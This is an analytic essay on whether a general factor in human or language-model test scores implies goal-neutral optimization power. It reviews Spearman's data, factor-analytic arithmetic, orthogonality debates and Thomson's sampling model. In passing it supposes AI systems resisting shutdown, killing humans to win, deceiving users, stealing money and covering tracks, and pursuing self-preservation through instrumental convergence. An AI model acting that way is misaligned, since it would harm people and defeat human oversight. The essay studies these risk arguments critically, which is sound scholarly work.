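# Whether a general factor in capability data implies goal-neutral optimization power

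## What a general factor is, and what goal-neutral power would be

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what a set of test scores have in common. Psychologists have studied one in human test scores, called *g*, since 1904, and researchers now look for something similar in the benchmark scores of language models. Goal-neutral optimization power, an idea from the theory of artificial agents, is the ability to bring about whatever outcomes a goal ranks highly, and to do so equally well for any goal after adjusting for how hard each goal is.

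Much of the argument about dangerous AI concerns goal-neutral power, because skill that would serve any aim would also serve a bad one. Most of the measurements, however, concern general factors. The two ideas have separate definitions, and neither definition includes the other, though the measurements may still turn out to be evidence about goal-neutral power.

### A school's marks in 1904

The psychologist Charles Spearman started with ordinary school examinations. He ranked the boys of a preparatory school in classics, French, English and mathematics, after correcting the class order for age. He added the smallest difference in pitch that each boy could hear and a ranking of the boys by musical talent. He tested thirty-three boys, but his main pitch figures cover only the twenty-two who took music lessons, because practice greatly affects how well someone hears differences in pitch.

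He then worked out the correlation between each pair of rankings. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the two rankings line up perfectly, at 0 they have no linear relation, and below 0 the boys who do well on one tend to do badly on the other. A grid that shows the correlation for every pair of tests is a correlation matrix, and Spearman's looked like this:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
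|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every pair of tests correlates positively, and the lowest correlation is 0.40, between pitch and music. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when all or nearly all the pairs in a test battery (a set of tests analysed together) correlate positively.

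Squaring the correlation between two subjects gives the share of variance they have in common, where variance is the standard measure of how spread out scores are. French and English marks correlated 0.67, and 0.67 × 0.67 is about 0.45, so the boys' English marks account for about 45% of the variance in their French marks and leave 55% unexplained. Some popular accounts skip the squaring and give the figure as 67%. Spearman squared the correlation, as he says in a footnote. For pitch and music, the shared variance is only 16%.

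The grid has a second pattern, which impressed Spearman more than the first. The numbers fall from left to right along almost any row. He wrote that they always do, though mathematics correlates slightly better with music than with pitch. In a simple theory that would produce this pattern, each test reflects one shared quantity to some degree, called the test's loading. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with higher loadings correlate better with the other tests. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman put the loading of classics at 0.99, French at 0.92 and music at 0.70. Squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the shared quantity accounts for, which on his figures was 49% for musical talent, with other influences accounting for the remaining 51%.

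He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The bracketed words leave open whether there is one Function or several, and he put its nature outside the scope of his work. He also found that not everything was shared. He calculated that what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped by 74% with what two French exercises had in common, and that the other 26% was peculiar to each language.

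The positive manifold also appears in data from far beyond one school. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, analysed seven short cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study in which some tests had more than 300,000 participants. All the correlations were positive, but they were much smaller than Spearman's, ranging from 0.074 to 0.490 with a mean of 0.232. Two tests with a correlation of 0.232 share about 5% of their variance, so a positive manifold can exist even when most of the variance on each test is unexplained by any other single test.

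### Four tests and two ways to summarize them

An invented battery of four tests can illustrate how a grid of correlations becomes one number. Every pair of tests correlates 0.5, and the scores are rescaled so that each test has a variance of 1, which gives the battery a total variance of 4.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most variance. One needs a rule to stop the weights growing for ever, and the usual rule is that their squares must add up to 1. Since the four tests are all alike, the best weights are equal, which makes each of them one half. The variance of the weighted sum has two sources:

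- Each test contributes its own variance times the square of its weight, or 1 × ¼. Four of those make 1.
- Each test also contributes through its correlation with each of the other three, at 0.5 × ¼ a time. There are twelve such terms, and they make 1.5.

The total, 2.5, is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. When all pairs of tests correlate equally, it equals 1 plus the correlation times the number of other tests, here 1 + 3 × 0.5. The four tests have a total variance of 4, so this one component accounts for 62.5% of it. The other three components split the remaining 37.5% equally. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for 25%, and there would be no reason to single one out.

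Strictly speaking, the general factor comes from a different calculation. It assumes Spearman's model, in which each score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings on the shared factor. If every correlation is 0.5 and the tests have equal loadings, each loading is the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance, both in each test and overall. The principal component accounted for 62.5% on the same data because a weighted sum of four tests always includes some of the variance specific to each test.

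In the UK Biobank tests, the first principal component accounted for 35.8% of the variance and the general factor for 26.5%. De la Fuente and colleagues stress that factor analysis models the effect of a factor on the tests, while principal component analysis only finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. The mean correlation among the seven tests, 0.232, gives a close estimate of the first component's share: (1 + 6 × 0.232) / 7, or about 34%. The true figure is a little higher because the correlations are unequal. The tests' loadings on the general factor, *g*, ranged from 0.231 to 0.766, so some tests reflected *g* far more than others. De la Fuente and colleagues also report that, across hundreds of studies with varied tests, *g* has accounted for between about 25% and 50% of the variance, depending on who took part and which tests they took.

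A general factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another on a set of tests, so it depends on both the group and the tests. If every boy in the school had got the same mark in French, the French marks would have had no variance and could not have correlated with anything, however much French the boys knew. People also choose the tests, so a battery is a sample of what people find useful, interesting or diagnostic. Schools examined French and mathematics because they valued them, and developers build coding benchmarks because people want code.

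The arithmetic is the same whether the rows of data are language models or boys. It doesn't show why a factor appears, and psychologists still disagree about how to explain *g*.

### Measuring power over outcomes

Optimization power is defined in terms of outcomes rather than test-takers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure it in the essay *Optimization* (2008). His measure uses the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's own preferences as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the system hit. The number of bits is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach the fraction's reciprocal, so one in two is 1 bit, one in four is 2 bits, and about one in a million is 20 bits.

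*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews this and other proposals, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best outcome out of eight. Suppose the outcomes are eight possible school timetables, and a program trying to keep pupils' waiting time between lessons short picks the second best. Two of the eight timetables are at least as good as its choice (the best one and the choice itself), so the fraction is 2/8 and the program has exerted 2 bits of optimization power. Picking the best timetable would have counted as 3 bits, and picking the worst as 0.

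The same timetable gets a different score if the goal changes. If the aim had been to make the pupils wait as long as possible, a reversed goal that ranks the same outcomes in the opposite order, seven of the eight timetables would be at least as good as the chosen one, and the program would get 0.19 bits. If the aim had been to save on heating, and the chosen timetable happened to be the cheapest to heat, the program would get 3 bits. The program's power in making the same choice is therefore 2 bits, 0.19 bits or 3 bits depending on the goal, and it is undefined until someone specifies one.

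In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky says that the calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure over the space of outcomes. He also considers the case where the goal is unknown. Thirty coin flips always produce some string of heads and tails that had odds of about one in a billion. Anyone can then invent a goal that ranks exactly that string first and credit the coin with 30 bits of optimization. His remedy is to count a guess about a system's goal only if it improves predictions of what the system will do next by more than it adds in complexity. One can sometimes recognize good optimization without knowing its final purpose. In Yudkowsky's example, a space traveller finds alien power cables made of a superb superconductor and admires them without knowing what the electricity is for. The traveller is still judging the cables against a goal, which is to carry current.

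His other ingredient, the measure over outcomes, deserves more attention than it has received. Plain counting assumes that all eight timetables are equally likely to arise without optimization. If a careless clerk would have chosen one of the two best half the time anyway, the second-best timetable represents 1 bit of optimization, not 2. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the point with tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. The number of bits can therefore depend as much on where an agent is as on what it can do. The same commenter imagines two buttons side by side, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but the outcomes represent very different numbers of bits.

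A count of bits is therefore not yet a measure of ability, and Yudkowsky does not claim that it is. He suggests dividing it by the resources used, and ends *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Cross-domain* means that the ability carries over from one domain to another, such as from chess to chemistry, not from one goal to another within chess. A boy who switches from French grammar to algebra changes the domain but still aims to get the answers right, whereas trying to fail his French exam would reverse his goal within the same domain. The six columns of Spearman's table vary the domain but not the goal.

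### When power is goal-neutral

An exam with twenty true-or-false questions also shows what goal-neutral power would be. There are 1,048,576 ways to fill it in, and only one gets everything right, so a perfect score counts as 20 bits of optimization power. Only one gets everything wrong, so the lowest possible mark also counts as 20 bits for someone who wants it. The two goals are equally difficult, since anyone who knows the answers can write down their opposites. A candidate with goal-neutral power would do equally well at both. A candidate who gets full marks when trying to pass, but ten out of twenty when trying to fail, has 20 bits of power for the first goal and less than 1 bit for the second.

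The idea of goal-neutral power has its roots in Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want, at least in theory. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he saw no reason why a search for good plans could not serve any purpose, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

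Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, using the example of a machine that wants to make paperclips. The weak form says that an agent with that goal is possible, because making paperclips is something one can work out how to do. The strong form says that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or otherwise defective, and that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Suppose aliens offered people enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make paperclips, and would remember to grow food and do science along the way. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at getting them as the people who wanted the money.

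The clause about the goal's own difficulty is needed because some goals are hard or impossible for any system. Yudkowsky mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, at which everybody fails, and a goal about a cryptographic code computed from the state of the whole universe, which nobody could begin to plan for. A low score on either would be no evidence about whether a system's abilities favour some goals over others. The clause also matters for more ordinary goals. Losing at chess is easy against an opponent who wants to win but can be hard against one who also wants to lose, so we can't directly compare a program's winning record with its losing record.

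Goal-neutrality uses the same standard as the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, but applies it to a particular system, or to whatever inside the system makes it capable, rather than to the space of possible designs. The thesis is that for each goal, at least one possible agent pursues it well. Yudkowsky notes that this does not require every design to suit every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that by construction can only care about what arrives through its senses, such as a reward signal. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, observes that the familiar argument from the range of possible minds is meant only to show that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation breaks the laws of logic or physics, which the essay calls a "very weak thesis". The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if a given language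 model were far better at some goals than at others of equal difficulty.

### From test scores to harmful goals in five steps

Suppose a company releases a language model that beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, and someone concludes that the new model would also be better at deceiving its users if it ever had that aim. The conclusion may be correct, but inferring it from the benchmark scores by way of a general factor requires five steps.

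1. *The scores correlate.* Models that do well on one test in the battery tend to do well on the rest. This is the positive manifold, and a correlation matrix is enough to check it.
2. *One capacity causes the correlations.* The general factor now stands for something inside the models that raises all the scores together, and is no longer only a summary of the scores. Spearman's bracket about a "group of Functions" marks the alternative.
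3. *That capacity extends to tasks nobody tested.* The battery holds human-chosen tasks. The claim is about the others as well, including tasks that no one has thought of or would care to set.
4. *It serves any goal.* A task outside the battery may still have the usual aim, a correct answer or a working program. This step says that the same capacity would be just as available for the opposite aim, or for an aim that no person has ever had, allowing for how hard the aim is.
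5. *So rising scores mean rising power to pursue a harmful goal.* Each new model that scores higher on the general factor would bring more optimization power to such a goal, if it had one.

It is easy to miss that "general" covers something different at each step of the argument, because the word fits every time. Spearman's factor was general across six school rankings. A capacity that covered untested tasks would be general across domains. Goal-neutral power would be general across goals, and exams give test-takers only one goal.

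## How arguments about AI risk rely on general intelligence

Hardly anyone who warns about AI has gone through all five steps from test scores to harmful goals. The best-known authors skip the first two, usually by including generality in their definition of intelligence, so they don't need a correlation matrix. This leaves open whether any real system fits the definition.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's scale

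The oldest of these arguments comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

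Good didn't need a general factor for the first machine, because he defined it as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines, whether or not that ability is related to the others. The difficulty comes with the next generation. The explosion continues only if the new machines are better at designing machines. For human intelligence as a whole to fall behind, all the other abilities have to keep improving too, either because the designers work on each one or because a single capacity raises them together (step 2). Good didn't say which. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In that half sentence he assumes, without discussion, that a machine that wasn't docile would have the same abilities (step 4).

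Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) similarly defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This covers many tasks that nobody has tested (step 3), though "of interest" limits it to domains that somebody cares about. The definition doesn't explain why one intellect would be good at all of them.

Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom puts machines on a single scale. AI starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, later matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity, and finally attains "strong superintelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote both Good and Bostrom when describing what they call the linear model of intelligence. Systems can be ranked on a single scale only if their abilities rise roughly together, so Bostrom's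 scale assumes step 1 for machines that don't exist yet and suggests step 2. Bostrom is more explicit about step 4. For his orthogonality thesis, he defines intelligence more narrowly, as skill at working out means to ends.

### Why the risk side doesn't argue from *g*

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (October 2008) includes step 3 through the word "cross-domain". Readers can more easily assume step 4 by accident, because his measure of optimization power accepts any preference ordering as input. Being able to measure a system against any preference ordering does not show that the system can serve any preference ordering.

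*What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, takes the same approach. It uses a definition from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized a large collection of definitions as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and calls this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. The definition specifies a wide range of environments. It mentions "goals" in the plural, but doesn't specify how varied they must be or whether the agent must be equally good at achieving all of them.

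None of this uses *g*, and defenders of general intelligence on the risk side have rejected the inference from *g*. They object that *g* describes differences within one species, whereas they're interested in whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, learn to do a huge variety of things. By analogy, they argue that someone inventing the aeroplane should ask how birds stay up at all, and that giving pigeons a battery of flying tests and extracting a general factor from the scores would be a strange way to find out. They count *g* as some evidence of general intelligence, since a world without general intelligence would probably have no *g* either, but they rest their case on the comparison between species.

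Because these arguments about AI risk don't rely on *g*, a critic who shows that *g* is a statistical artefact hasn't refuted them. But if differences among people are the wrong place to look for general intelligence, differences among language models look like a poor place too, so their proponents can't easily cite a general factor in benchmark scores as confirmation.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues openly from *g*. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), he cites a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test. He compares it with the correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands. These correlations correspond to about 52% and 58% shared variance. He argues that if "strength" is a useful concept, "intelligence" should be too. He says the same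 pattern holds among species and among AI systems, since GPT-4 beats GPT-2 on both halves of the SAT. He lists schooling, nutrition, test-taking skill, brain size and several other causes, so his version of step 2 is loose, with many causes pushing the scores in the same direction.

Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger, and an AI good enough at designing chips could likewise get itself more computing power. He says this shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. The example weakens the case for needing a general factor, because opening the lid takes only grip strength, and the story would be the same if grip strength had nothing to do with leg strength. The essay also doesn't reach step 4, because it discusses how much a system can do but not what goals it might have.

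*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* assumes the strongest form of step 2, that a single principle underlies all general intelligence. It admits that human cognition looks messy and that the assumption may seem idiosyncratic. One of its analogies is Turing-completeness, a system's ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

### An AI that accepts any goal

Liron Shapira uses the same analogy for goals in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (2023). Early video games such as Breakout ran on circuits that could play only that game. Manufacturers now put a general-purpose chip into almost everything, including electric toothbrushes, and install a program for each product. Shapira expects AI to change in the same way. He calls an AI goal-complete if it takes an arbitrary goal as input and outputs actions that effectively steer the future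 toward that goal. The goal would be like the installed program, and the same machinery would do the steering whatever the goal was.

This is an explicit statement of step 4. Shapira also comes close to step 5. He saw GPT-4 as the furthest anyone had got in steering toward outcomes across the huge range of things people can ask for in words, and he predicts that algorithms that keep improving at this will one way or another converge on goal-complete AI.

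A commenter objected that the idea of goal-completeness fails if "any goal" is meant literally, because under the no-free-lunch theorems no method beats blind search on average across all possible goals. Shapira replied that most Turing machines would print near-random strings too long for any computer on earth to produce, yet nobody considers this a flaw in Turing-completeness. The commenter then asked whether a machine that tries random actions forever is goal-complete, since it would eventually hit any target. Shapira agreed that at some point very slow or weak steering becomes a degenerate case of the concept.

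By the end of the exchange, Shapira has narrowed his claim from "any goal" to "a very broad range of goals". He says humans count as goal-complete because many people "in the smartest quartile" can make plans that do much better than chance across that range. This is interesting and probably true, but it doesn't establish goal-neutral power, because the analogy with computing fails on a key point. Two universal computers running the same program produce the same output, even if one takes longer, whereas steering comes in degrees. A system might manage 20 bits of optimization toward one goal and 2 bits toward its opposite, and it would be doing better than chance at both. Whether it counts as goal-complete depends on the word "effectively", for which Shapira gives no threshold.

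### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument of using "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

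Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each is read charitably. But premise 1 uses "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it, while premise 2 uses it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument whose key word changes meaning between the premises is invalid, even if both premises are true. They add that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because orthogonality would then hold only for that part.

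They try to repair the argument by using one sense of intelligence throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks false to them, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. Someone brought up to care only about making paperclips could come to reject that goal, so an AI that thinks far better than people do should be able to as well. Anyone who disagrees has to hold that the AI couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the revision, each of which is sometimes true of humans.

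If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the problem is instead with premise 1. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing program would have to reason about the wider situation. People do this all the time. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

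Müller and Cannon think general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a goal, and they find it arbitrary to limit that ability where the risk argument requires. They imagine a massively improved AlphaGo and list fourteen thoughts it might have. People who warn about AI accept that it could think it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but they seem to deny that it could think some things are more important than winning at Go.

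They also consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals is impossible. They reply that the argument's supporters neither state nor justify this assumption. The second is that an AI could see what was right but have no motivation to do it, in which case the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. They conclude that there is not yet a sound argument that AI poses an existential risk, but admit that they could be wrong and that highly capable instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage.

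In Müller and Cannon's chess example, the game stays the same while the adult's goal changes from winning to losing. Müller and Cannon are interested in how the adult decides to lose, and they assume that someone who can win can also lose on purpose. That assumption is a small instance of step 4, and it is surely right when the opponent is a child who is trying to win.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021) answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because he defines an AI's goals as what it acts towards. The remaining question is whether it would ever revise them.

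Häggström thinks an AI would rarely change its goal. If an AI's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, it would judge whether to care about ecosystems instead by the number of paperclips that would result. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it wouldn't switch. He allows for some odd exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first one adopts the new goal, and offer it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI would then change its goal, because that would result in more paperclips.

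For the list of thoughts, he distinguishes the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it's true. A superintelligent Go player could consider any thought that humans can. But intelligence also involves avoiding false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then keeping a promise isn't better than breaking it when the number of wins stays the same. On this account, the machine can consider the moral thought but rejects it because it is intelligent.

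Häggström admits that this assumes "better" has no objective meaning. He says morality could stop the machine only if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but concedes that his defence is a little circular, because he assumed from the start that an AI can have a stable final goal. He adds that the Tall Order might not save anyone even if it were true. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible from every kilogram of matter, the AI might replace human brains with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

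Häggström has the better case on the narrow question of whether the risk argument survives. Because a risk is only a possibility, Müller and Cannon would have to show that reflection reliably leads superintelligent AI away from goals that are bad for people. They have shown only that humans sometimes revise their goals, and many intelligent people have thought hard about terrible goals and kept them.

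Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental is less helpful. He says he would be hard-pressed to name an aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that intelligence serves every goal equally well. Every utensil in a kitchen can be useful for some recipe while the kitchen is badly equipped for others. Häggström therefore defends the possibility of a clever agent with a bad goal, but he doesn't support step 4 as a claim about a particular system. The AlphaGo discussion doesn't settle that claim either, because AlphaGo's limitation is that it works in only one domain.

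### Whether intelligence has to be one thing

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to the idea of a single scale of general intelligence, which they define as the ability to use information to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. They accept that some systems have more of this breadth than others, but they deny that a unified capacity lies behind it or that one number can fairly summarize it. An overall score would require listing every type of task and giving each a weight. A system might score 3.56 under one set of weights and very differently under another that is equally plausible. Humans look impressive on lists that humans draw up, but they can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

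Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and prone to mistakes that few humans would make. They note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this doesn't establish human-level general intelligence. They say such tests at best correlate with some broader capacity in humans, so a good score on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability in an AI system. They also argue that sceptics can't use one bizarre failure to prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

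How much this matters depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose one judge ranks systems by adding up their scores on two tests, another judge uses two different tests, and all four tests are equally varied. If every pair of tests correlates 0.1, the judges' totals correlate only about 0.18, and the choice of tests matters a great deal. If every pair correlates 0.9, the totals correlate about 0.95, and the choice makes little difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that a single scale throws away a lot of information *to the extent that* the correlations are weak. So their objection to a single scale is partly empirical. Their warning about untested tasks holds either way, because strong correlations within a set of tests don't show how systems will perform on tasks outside it.

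Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument weakens Bostrom's scale more than his definition. We can recognize a machine that beats people at both chess and chemistry without weighing one against the other, so "virtually all domains" hardly requires a common unit. Häggström avoids needing one in the same way. In a footnote he calls intelligence multidimensional, and takes an increase in it to mean an improvement on at least one dimension with no loss on the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything is much less likely than one with an uneven profile, but the definition could still make sense if that prediction is right.

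Their claim about goals matters more for step 4. They count types of goal among the dimensions of intelligence, so a system can be good at pursuing one type and bad at another. On their view, anyone who thinks a particular system is equally capable across goals has to show that it is.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the unity of intelligence much earlier. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In two later essays, *The Betterness Explosion* and *I Still Don't Get Foom*, Hanson argued that "intelligence" is an average over many mental capacities. He compared it to "betterness". People can often agree that one thing is better than another overall, but nobody expects to discover a theory of betterness that would improve everything at once.

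Hanson also disliked Yudkowsky's idea of dividing optimization power by resources. He said an economist would ask how output on each task changes with each input, and then which inputs should be called "intelligence". Researchers have done something like this for IQ in humans, but he didn't see how to extend it to arbitrary systems and tasks. Yudkowsky replied that a creative mind often gets what it wants by bypassing the tasks on the economist's diagram. This is a fair point about why cleverness is hard to measure, but it gives no reason to think cleverness is one thing. Hanson shows that a word for an average needn't name a cause. The capacities in the average could still share a cause, and step 2 is the claim that they do.

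Some defenders of the risk argument accept that intelligence may be a bundle of capacities and say that this weakens their case only slightly. An AI that was good at designing chips, writing code and running experiments could use those skills to improve its successors, even if it was bad at unrelated tasks. This seems right as a defence of the claim that dangerous AI is possible, but it's less convincing as a defence of forecasts from benchmark scores. Almost any hard test would track a single underlying capacity, but if intelligence is a bundle, forecasters have to work out which capacities a harmful plan would use and test those.

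### What the risk argument requires

A system is dangerous if it's good enough at a harmful goal that it might have or that somebody might give it, even if it's much worse at other goals. An AI could be superb at stealing money and covering its tracks but unable to make a sensible plan for counting the grains of sand on a beach. Its power would be nowhere near goal-neutral, but it would still be dangerous. Müller and Cannon concede that capable instrumental AI could do damage if people designed or used it badly, and that damage doesn't depend on neutrality either.

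Many versions of the argument also rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals often call for similar sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation. Müller and Cannon leave this premise out of their reconstruction, though they discuss it later. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) notes that the usual views about superintelligence frequently depend on it together with orthogonality. If the thesis is correct, an AI that was good at a few such sub-goals could be dangerous with many different final goals, including some it would never achieve. It would still have to use those skills for whichever final goal it had, but that requires much less than equal skill at everything.

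If optimization power were fully goal-neutral, people could predict a system's power to do harm without measuring it. A developer could estimate a model's capacity for deception from its scores in mathematics and coding. Trying to build an AI that was competent only at good ends would also be futile, much like trying to teach someone to drive blue cars but not red ones. Without neutrality, the developer's estimate could be wrong in either direction. A model whose training rewarded only honest answers might be worse at deception than the developer estimated, while a model that had practised bluffing in thousands of negotiation games might be much better.

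## What the mathematics of a general factor can prove

Step 2 of the argument from test scores to harmful goals moves from positive correlations to a single capacity that causes them. The first principal component is often cited as evidence for that capacity, but it adds no evidence beyond the correlations. Every test has a positive weight on it and it accounts for a large share of the variance because both facts follow from the correlations by arithmetic. Several models with no general cause also produce the same correlations.

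### Why the first component always appears

The first component's variance is the sum of the squared weights, which is always 1, plus a contribution from the correlations. Each pair of tests contributes twice the product of its two weights and its correlation. The best weights are therefore the ones that make the correlations' total contribution as large as possible.

If the correlations are all positive, the best weights are all positive too. Suppose music had a negative weight and every other test had a positive one. Every pair that includes music would then have a negative product, which lowers the variance. Removing the minus sign leaves the squares unchanged and makes those pairs raise the variance instead, so the original weights weren't the best. A weight of zero isn't the best either, because giving the unused test a small weight adds variance in proportion to that weight, while reducing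 the other weights to compensate lowers the variance only in proportion to its square. This is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices whose entries are all positive.

The later components can't also have all positive weights. The products of the first and second components' weights on each test must add up to zero, which is impossible if all the weights are positive. The second component therefore always has positive weights on some tests and negative weights on others. If a researcher finds that the first component's weights are all positive and the second contrasts verbal with spatial tests, the way the tests are grouped may be informative, but the first component's positive signs and the second's mixed signs were inevitable.

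The size of the first component is also largely fixed in advance, and adding up the correlations is enough to bound it. If all *n* tests have equal weights, the four-test formula still works with the mean correlation, and the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1) × that mean. The first component uses the weights that maximize variance, so its eigenvalue is at least that large. In Spearman's school table, the fifteen correlations have a mean of 0.614, so the first component's variance is at least 1 + 5 × 0.614, or 4.07 out of a total of 6, which is 68%. The first eigenvalue of a positive matrix also can't exceed the largest row total. Here that is the classics row, which totals 4.60 including 1 for its correlation with itself, so the share is at most 77%.

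The equal-weights formula also works for language models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed four benchmarks over successive periods. In one period, their mean correlation was 0.73 and the first component accounted for 80% of the variance. In another, the figures were 0.90 and 92%. The formula gives the same two percentages, allowing for rounding, so the component's share adds little information beyond the mean correlation.

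In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) makes this complaint about human intelligence research, comparing it to compiling a list of large square numbers and then discovering that none of them is prime. To see how large a factor arbitrary correlations would produce, he invented five tests and had a computer pick each correlation between them at random from 0 to 1, discarding sets of correlations that no real data could have. Across a thousand repetitions, a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When he kept the correlations below 0.5, it still accounted for 29%, close to the roughly one-third he gives as typical of *g* in real intelligence tests.

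Shalizi's simulations start with positive correlations, however, so they can't explain why real tests have them. The algebra allows abilities to trade off against each other. In his analysis of car models, the first component mostly reflected size, and fuel economy had a negative weight on it because bigger cars use more petrol. Human mental tests could have shown similar trade-offs, but their scores correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, agree that a general factor is a mathematical consequence of positive correlations, and conclude that the correlations are what need explaining.

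### A hundred independent elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson found an explanation that required no general cause in 1914 and published it two years later. He supposed that every mental test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements, and that the samples overlap.

Suppose there are 100 independent elements, and people's levels on each have a variance of 1. A test picks 50 elements at random, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on those 50.

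- The variances of independent elements add up, so each test has a variance of 50.
- A second test picks half of all the elements, so on average it picks 25 of the 50 that the first test uses.
- The two scores vary together only through the elements they share, so their expected covariance is 25 and their expected correlation is 25/50, or 0.5.

Four such tests reproduce the earlier four-test battery, including the component that accounts for 62.5% of the variance. The match is approximate in any one draw because the overlap between any two tests varies by chance, but it nearly always falls between 20 and 30 elements. About six elements would appear in all four tests by chance. With ten tests, the expected number common to all of them is 100/1,024, or about 0.1. Most likely the ten tests have no element in common, yet their correlations average 0.5.

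The general factor in this example corresponds to a person's total over the 100 elements. That total correlates 0.71 with each test, the same as the loading from factor analysis of the four-test battery. People with high totals tend to do well on every test, but two people can have the same total with quite different strengths.

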